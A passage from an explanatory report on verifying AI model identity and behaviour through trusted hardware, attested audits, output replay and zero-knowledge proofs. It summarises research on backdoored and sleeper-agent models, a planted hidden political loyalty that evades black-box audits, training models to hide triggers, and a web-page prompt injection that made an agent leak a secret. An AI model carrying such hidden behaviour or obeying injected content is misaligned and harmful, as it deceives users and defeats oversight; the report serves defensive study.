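The audit is difficult to arrange if the developer won't release the weights and the auditor won't release the test. An auditor has good reason to keep its questions secret, since a developer that has seen them can train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose bringing the two together inside a TEE:

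1. The TEE starts from a published software image, creates a pair of encryption keys and attests to the public one.
2. The developer encrypts the model with that key, and the auditor encrypts the test questions and the code that marks the answers.
3. The software in the TEE hashes the model and the test, then runs the test in a sandbox so that neither party's code can interfere with the hashes.
4. The TEE publishes the overall score with an attestation that ties it to both hashes, then shuts down.
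5. When the model goes into service, another TEE fetches these records and refuses to run a model with a different hash. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

The score, the hashes, the attestations, the software image and the scripts for building it are all published. A transparency log holds the audit records, so the developer can't quietly replace a bad score.

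Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype with one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which can't use a GPU. They compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into the available memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summaries and ToxicChat for harmful requests.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Summary score | Toxic answers |
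|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 0.58 | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for the CPU without an enclave. The extra cost comes mostly from using CPUs, so a GPU in confidential mode should remove most of it. Schnabl and colleagues expected such a GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times, and later measurements on Nvidia's chips suggest it is much lower.

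Compression explains only part of the 7.5-point drop in MMLU accuracy, because the GPU setup also allowed a different input length. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, which counted only answers in the requested form, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% and an 8-bit version scored 57.5%. With 500 questions, chance can easily move a score by two points. Each toxicity rate represents only 10 to 13 toxic answers, too few to show a difference.

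The design lets a developer have the compressed copy audited and then serve the full model. An attestation shows that the copy was made from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues would accept the copy's score as a valid approximation. But the attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike. The hospital should ask for a test of the model that will write its letters, which can be run on a large enough confidential GPU.

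Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case AWS. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and let each reader choose which report to believe, but then a failure in any one of those TEEs would expose the weights and the questions.

A team from Google and several outside organisations has since run such a test on a commercial model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team loaded Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite onto an H100 in confidential mode. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a second private set of prompts.

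Google also kept its code for running the model secret, and secret code could copy the prompts out of the TEE. The intended safeguard is an automatic check that the secret parts of the code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. Gemini's code relied on too many proprietary functions for the check to cover all of it, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation reports, so AVERI relied partly on the company whose model it was testing. Trask and colleagues describe no way for a customer to confirm that Google serves the weights that AVERI tested. They found that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

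### Proving that a guardrail ran

Many services pass a model's answers through a guardrail, a program or second model that looks for harmful or false content. Users can't normally tell whether the guardrail ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for developers who want to prove that they use a public guardrail while keeping the rest of their AI agent secret.

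The developer puts the guardrail inside a public program, f, and the agent's messages all pass through f. The TEE measures f at launch and only then loads the secret agent. For a request x and a response r, the TEE signs

(m, H(x, r)),

where m is the measurement of f and H is a hash function. The user compares m with the published program, recalculates the hash from the text on the screen and checks the signature. If everything matches, the guardrail ran before the user received that response. In simulated attacks, the check caught every altered guardrail, signed report and response.

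Jin and colleagues tried the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. On two sets of prompts, the agent took 25% and 38% longer to respond than it did outside a TEE. The 38% increase raised the average response time from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. The guardrails themselves took 28% to 30% longer to run. Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The server cost only 19 cents per hour, but this was 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise have been enough.

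Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. One guardrail in their tests, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test it repeatedly to find harmful answers that get through. The agent, which is kept secret, might also run commands inside the TEE that bypass the guardrail, unless f accepts only text such as prompts.

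The experiment had another gap, because Llama Guard ran outside the TEE, on a service that sells access to many models. The signature therefore shows that f sent the text to that service and used its reply, but the user has to trust the service that the reply came from Llama Guard. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether to trust outside services. Running Llama Guard inside the TEE would close the gap.

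A useful guardrail for the hospital would compare the allergies in each note with those in the letter. A signed letter would show that the comparison took place, but the hospital would still need to know how often the guardrail misses an allergy.

### Attesting the settings, steering and filters

The right weights can still produce unexpected letters if other software changes their output. Camargo, who proved that text alone can't show whether a preference comes from the weights or from the serving software, proposes that the server sign a statement covering both:

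R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t).

Here θ stands for the weights, I for any rules that steer or filter the output, S for the sampling settings, C for the serving code and t for the time. Steering can mean raising the scores of certain next tokens or altering values the model calculates internally. A longer version of the statement adds separate hashes for the system prompt and the document search.

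The provider would record every policy change in a signed log. Approved reviewers would read the rules themselves, while everyone else would see only the hashes, which are enough to tell whether the service has changed since the audit. Current hardware has room for such records. For example, one of TDX's extendable registers can hold the inference software and its configuration, according to Cohere's *verifying deployment*.

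Separate hashes are more useful than one hash of everything, which would show that something had changed but not what. If the auditor can see that only the sampling temperature has changed, it may need to repeat just a few tests.

Some rules need closer reading because they treat users differently. Camargo describes a hypothetical policy that steers people more strongly if they seem receptive. The policy's hash would be the same for everyone, so two hospitals could receive identical attestation reports but differently slanted letters. A reviewer has to check what information about the user a rule can use.

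### What counts as the same model

Ristea and Mavroudis include in a configuration anything that may materially affect the behaviour under test. They need the word "materially" because even a different type of GPU can change how numbers round, and an audit that expired with every hardware replacement would be little use. The auditor has to decide which changes would undermine its findings and list them in the report. In five common cases, the hash of the original weights is not enough.

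| Case | What the server has to measure |
|---|---|
| Compressed weights | The compressed file. To link it to the original: the original's hash, the compression program and its settings |
| Add-on adapter | The adapter file, how the software combines it with the weights, and which requests use it |
| Router | The routing program and its settings, every model it can choose, and the model it chose for each answer |
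| System prompt | The complete text given to the model, including the template around the user's message |
| Outside tool | The tool's definition and permissions, and the exact request and reply each time |

Compressed weights share the original's history but may behave differently. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, a 2-bit version was less accurate than the 4-bit and 8-bit versions, mostly because it more often failed to answer in the requested format. An auditor could reasonably treat a compressed file as a new model derived from a known one, and repeat at least the tests that matter most to the customer.

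An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. If the software merges the adapter into the main file, the file's hash changes and the hospital's check fails. If the software keeps the adapter separate, the main file doesn't change, and a server that measures only that file will produce a valid report for a model that behaves quite differently.

A router sends each request to one of several models, perhaps using a cheaper one for simple requests. Suppose model A leaves out an allergy in 0.1% of letters and model B in 2%. If the router sends 10% of notes to B, the overall rate is 0.29%. If it sends 30% to B when the servers are busy, the rate rises to 0.67%, although no file has changed. The auditor would have to test the router under different loads, and the hospital would need a record of which model wrote each letter. Tinfoil's *simple attestation architecture*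 attests both the server that routes a request and the one that runs the model, so the user can check the software on each.

The system prompt is easy to measure but often changes. A prompt that contains today's date has a new hash every day, so the server should hash the fixed text and the filled-in values separately. If the hospital wrote the prompt, it can calculate the expected hash itself. If the provider keeps the prompt secret, the hospital can only tell whether the prompt has changed since the audit.

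Outside tools are the hardest case because their contents can change without the provider doing anything. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* demonstrates an attack in which a malicious web page made an agent send out a user's secret, although the agent's software and weights were exactly as attested. If the hospital's model looks up drugs in an online database, the database's entries change while its address stays the same. The auditor can test how the model handles correct, outdated and malicious replies, but the server has to record the actual replies as they arrive because the auditor can't test future ones in advance.

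### Identity and behaviour

Critics can object that verifying which model is running does not verify how it behaves. If the auditor missed a fault in March, the chain of matching hashes will confirm that the hospital is using the faulty model. Some faults are also very hard to find because someone hid them on purpose.

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, if digital signatures are secure, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find. The classifier misbehaves only on inputs that contain a valid signature, which a tester can't make without the private key. In Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent experiment, a language model's hidden behaviour survived further safety training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that training a model against prompts designed to expose such behaviour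 can teach it to hide its trigger better. Certifying the model afterwards would then create a false sense of security.

Standard audits did badly in a recent experiment. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) used adapters to give three sizes of Qwen 2.5 a hidden loyalty to one politician. In narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme actions for that politician. They did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger the behaviour and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that should not have triggered it.

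Five standard testing techniques found nothing unless the testers knew whom the model favoured, even when they knew the circumstances that triggered its loyalty. When testers had the name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model, so a larger audit might have found something without the name. But an automated auditor that held longer conversations also couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals unless it had the name.

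Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate samples of the training conversations for signs of trouble. It identified planted examples, though less precisely when these made up only about 3% of the data. An auditor can do this for the hospital's model only if the training certificate identifies the dataset, so the first link in the chain can help reveal a fault that the second missed.

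Tests miss some faults, but defenders of attestation can argue that verifying which configuration is running makes the tests more useful. Auditors can combine their results only if they know they tested the same configuration. If ten auditors each send it 1,000 requests, the chance that all of them miss a fault affecting one request in 10,000 is 37%, compared with 90% for a single auditor. Combining tests helps little against a trigger that no tester would think to type.

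Knowing which model produced an answer also helps people trace the effects of flaws discovered later. Ristea and Mavroudis compare this to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which lists affected versions so that users can check whether they have one. If a researcher found in December that the model 7a90… omitted allergies for one clinic's patients, the hospital could search its signed records for the letters that model wrote and contact the patients. Without those records, it might have to review every letter since June. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's operator, who could prove in court after an accident that an audited model had been driving. They add that attestation catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

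This is a good answer for faults that somebody eventually finds, but it does not protect patients harmed before then or by faults that nobody finds. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore call a stable identity necessary but not sufficient for a safety claim.

### Who has examined secret weights

Anyone can download a public model, hash the file and test it, but outsiders can't examine a secret model using only its hash. A developer could train a model with a hidden loyalty, publish its hash and serve exactly that file, and every check the hospital made would succeed. As with unpublished code, the hash is evidence of quality only if someone the hospital trusts has examined the file and reported the results.

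An inspector with access to a model's weights can examine it more deeply than one who can only prompt it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read a backdoor's trigger phrase from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. On the model used in most of the paper's experiments, the method's top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was often part of the trigger. However, an attacker who knows the method can train the model to hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

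An auditor can examine a model's weights without taking a copy of them. Tinfoil (2026) worked with a researcher at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, on running evaluations inside a TEE. These evaluations use more than the model's answers, but only the agreed results leave the TEE. A developer that would refuse to hand over its weights might accept this arrangement.

The hospital also has to trust whoever wrote the test. If the questions are secret, outsiders see only the score and a hash of the test, so they can't tell whether a high score just means the questions were easy. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so at least one public body knows whether the test covers drug allergies.

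## Checking a model's answers without trusted hardware

An attestation report is only as reliable as the signing key in the chip, and researchers have extracted such keys. An auditor who has the weights can instead run the model again on some of the hospital's notes and compare the results with the letters. The comparison is complicated because a language model picks its words partly at random and different machines round its calculations differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs, even with the deliberate randomness removed.

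### Replaying the random choices

Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, makes the random choices repeatable by giving the provider's and the verifier's machines the same seed. The provider commits to a specification of the weights, their numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed, which the customer can choose. It then returns only the ordinary answer. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model. This takes less computing than generating the answer did, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

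Most serving software gives each possible next token i a total,

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

and picks the token with the highest one. Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the sampling temperature and gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed. The verifier recalculates the totals and measures how far the provider's token falls short:

δ = highest total − total of the provider's token.

Suppose a letter begins "The patient", the temperature is 1 and the verifier gets these invented values:

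| Next word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 8.0 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| is | 7.2 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| denies | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

If the provider's letter continues with "was", δ is zero. If it continues with "is", δ is 0.1, which rounding on a different GPU could explain. If it continues with "denies", δ is 3.1, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier caps very large values of δ and averages δ over a batch of tokens.

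The verifier sets a threshold by running the agreed specification on trusted machines, possibly with several types of GPU, and recording the averages. It flags a provider only if the provider's average is higher than nearly all of these. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. They scored how well it separated honest batches from faulty ones, counting only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For weights compressed to 4 bits, the score passed 0.999 within 300 tokens, less than one discharge letter. Storing the model's intermediate results (the KV cache) in 8 bits was a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method detects these changes far better than the black-box tests that users can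 run alone, which often miss compression altogether.

The results depend on which machines count as honest. For the 30-billion-parameter model, one legitimate serving program differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so the researchers left it out of their main results. Even then, the average couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest machines had different GPUs, though it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

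Many providers don't let customers set the seed. A customer can still ask for answers at temperature zero, where the random numbers have no effect, but a dishonest host could run the right model only for those requests. A developer checking its own servers doesn't have this problem. Replaying a sample of answers would probably have exposed the 2025 fault that sometimes stopped Anthropic's software from choosing the most likely token.

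### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates while producing its answer. They carry more information than the words of the answer, so a verifier needs fewer tokens to check it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Each record takes up 258 bytes.

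The verifier recalculates the values and compares the exponents, which give each number's rough size, and then the remaining digits. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. Across different GPUs and serving programs, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Runs with a substituted model always had at least 125, and runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but its developers doubt that it can reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculations unless both sides use the same setup.

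An earlier method, *SVIP* (2024), trains a small program to turn a model's hidden values, or activations, into an identifier. It missed fewer than 5% of substitutions and raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of honest cases. Ong and colleagues object that a trusted party has to train this program, and that a provider could learn the customers' secret by becoming a customer itself. Karvonen and colleagues also have an activation check, which compresses the activations by random projection and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

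A provider can fool an activation check by generating the answer with a cheap model, then running the expensive model over the finished text to get the right activations. This saves money because processing existing text costs less than generating it. Replaying the random sampling from its seed would expose the substitution, so a verifier that can get the seed should use both checks.

Activation checks are already used where strangers supply the computers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on answers generated on machines that its organisers didn't control. Validators checked the work with TOPLOC, rewarding hosts for valid batches and penalising them for invalid ones. They could check a random sample, because a host that doesn't know which batches will be checked has a reason to do all of them honestly.

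### Making inference repeatable

If honest runs matched exactly, the verifier wouldn't need a threshold. On a busy server, the order of additions often depends on how many requests the GPU is handling at once. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup, wrote GPU routines that keep the order fixed regardless of load. In its 2025 test on an 8-billion-parameter model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with these routines, about 60% longer.

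The routines give identical results only if the model, software and type of GPU stay the same. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that making all systems calculate alike would lose the advantages of diverse hardware and software. The paper also shows that differences in how systems calculate can reveal a service's GPU and serving software from the text it generates alone. A customer could use this to check that a host provides the hardware it promised.

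### Testing companies that host open models

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies host the models and sell access to them. Customers who get poor answers from a host may blame the model. Moonshot therefore released K2 Vendor Verifier, which compares each host's tool calls (the model's requests to use other software) with those of a reference version. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts in the 2025 results reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference version.

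These statistics are coarse. A low score could come from compressed weights or from software that garbles tool calls, and a host that passes might still treat ordinary text differently. The statistics work best as a screen to help a customer choose which host to examine. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough GPUs can then replay that host's answers to look for the cause.

### Proofs that don't require a copy of the weights

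A customer of a closed model cannot check an answer by replaying it, because the customer lacks the weights, the hidden parts of the prompt and the seed (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). The provider can instead publish a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash, and give a zero-knowledge proof that an answer came from those weights.

In 2024, zkLLM could prove inference on models of up to 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of them to process each token, so proving its inference takes much less computation than its size suggests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for the same model.

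| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama 2 70B | 5 of 163 parts of one inference | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | 46 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | A 1,024-token request | About 9 s, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes, but not the model's design |

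Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve has a per-GPU overhead of 72 to 94 times relative to ordinary serving. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, this comparison is with processing prompts. Generating text is slower than processing prompts, so the ratio should be lower for a service that mostly generates text. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times, but relative to Sable's own software for running the model.

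For the hospital, proving the letters is more practical than these ratios suggest. If each note and letter together fit into 4,096 tokens, Sable could prove a day's 300 letters in under eight hours on one GPU. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents each, the day's proofs would cost about $19. However, Sable is unsuitable for closed models because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which the hospital would reach in a little over two months. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but is limited to 1,024 tokens, which may be too few for a long note and its letter.

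Both systems prove answers from a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences but changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 had the same top-ranked next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If differences at the 6.8% rate were independent, a 100-token answer would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times. As this estimate would suggest, Ticong reports that none of 192 answers from ordinary serving software matched FlashProve's model at every position. A provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the whole-number model, and the auditor has to test that version.

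The proofs also differ in how much of an answer they cover. By default, FlashProve checks only one generated token. An optional mode checks the whole answer, but by a looser standard, and can't detect whether the provider cut it short. Sable covers every token, the stopping rule, and random sampling from an agreed seed.

Proving only a random part of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) first has the provider commit to the intermediate results of the entire inference. In its test on a 70-billion-parameter model, the system always proved the parts next to the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If only one of those 161 was false, the chance of catching it was 3/161, or 1.9%. A provider could also keep inventing new results until the random choice missed the false part, unless someone else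 supplies the random number after the provider commits.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also reveals only samples of a committed calculation. The method takes milliseconds where zkLLM takes minutes, but it relies on different models leaving distinguishable traces, which is a weaker basis than zkLLM's cryptography.

Song's system checks samples of ordinary floating-point inference and accepts results within calculated rounding limits, so the provider needn't serve a special version of the model. But with the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song reports a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model in 450 seconds, but hasn't yet completed the argument that the faster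 version used for it reveals nothing about the weights.

### Comparison with attestation

None of the checks described so far hides the hospital's notes from the cloud company. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the customer, but the cloud company still reads the prompt. Replaying also exposes the notes to the verifier. The hospital can avoid that by mixing notes about invented patients with its real ones, so that the cloud company can't single them out, and replaying only the invented ones.

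Cryptography can hide prompts from a provider without the use of a TEE. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) shows how to add verification, with little extra computation, to services that already use homomorphic encryption or split the calculation among several parties, though both of these techniques slow inference considerably. In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) propose a protocol for open models that both hides prompts and verifies answers. The hospital still needs a TEE for large models at normal speed.

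Replaying a model's answers requires its full weights, so only the developer or an auditor it trusts can do this for a closed model. To check an attestation report or a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital needs only a hash of the weights or a commitment to them.

Attestation reduces speed by a few percent and can cover every request, but it mostly describes what the server loaded at start-up. Replays and proofs check the answers themselves, so they can reveal a bug or an intrusion that began after start-up. Replaying every answer would take a second set of GPUs, and a small sample will probably miss a fault that affects one request in 10,000. A provider could also commit to all its answers and prove only those the hospital picks afterwards, which would deter systematic cheating with a small part of the computation needed to prove every answer.

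An operator with a stolen signing key can forge an attestation report, but the key doesn't help them fake a replay on the auditor's machine or a mathematical proof. The proof still depends on sound cryptography and correct software. Anthropic's collaborators checked FlashProve's protocol with the proof assistant Lean, but that guarantee doesn't cover the fast program most people would use to verify proofs. Proofs also can't expose answers that a provider never discloses, which matters more to a regulator than to the hospital. *Beyond Training* rates no check on inference as adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

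### Choosing and combining methods

For confidentiality, the hospital should choose a TEE. Replaying can add some protection for the weights. An intruder might smuggle them out in pieces by altering the model's choice of words, but a fixed seed leaves little freedom to do so, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that replaying could help detect such hidden messages.

For transparency, replaying is the best choice if the weights are open, since it takes little compute and needs no special chip. With a closed model, attestation is the practical option today. Zero-knowledge proofs could become a better option than attestation for a few important answers, such as a letter in a lawsuit, if the provider has served a provable version of the model from the start.

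None of these methods establishes provenance, for which the hospital still needs a record or proof of training.

The hospital needs both privacy and proof of which model is running, so it should combine attestation with replaying outputs. It could check the server's report before sending any notes, and have the March auditor replay several letters about invented patients each week. If the reports pass but the replays fail, either the approved software has a fault or someone has defeated the chip. Even if both pass, an operator with a stolen key might be running the right model while reading every note.
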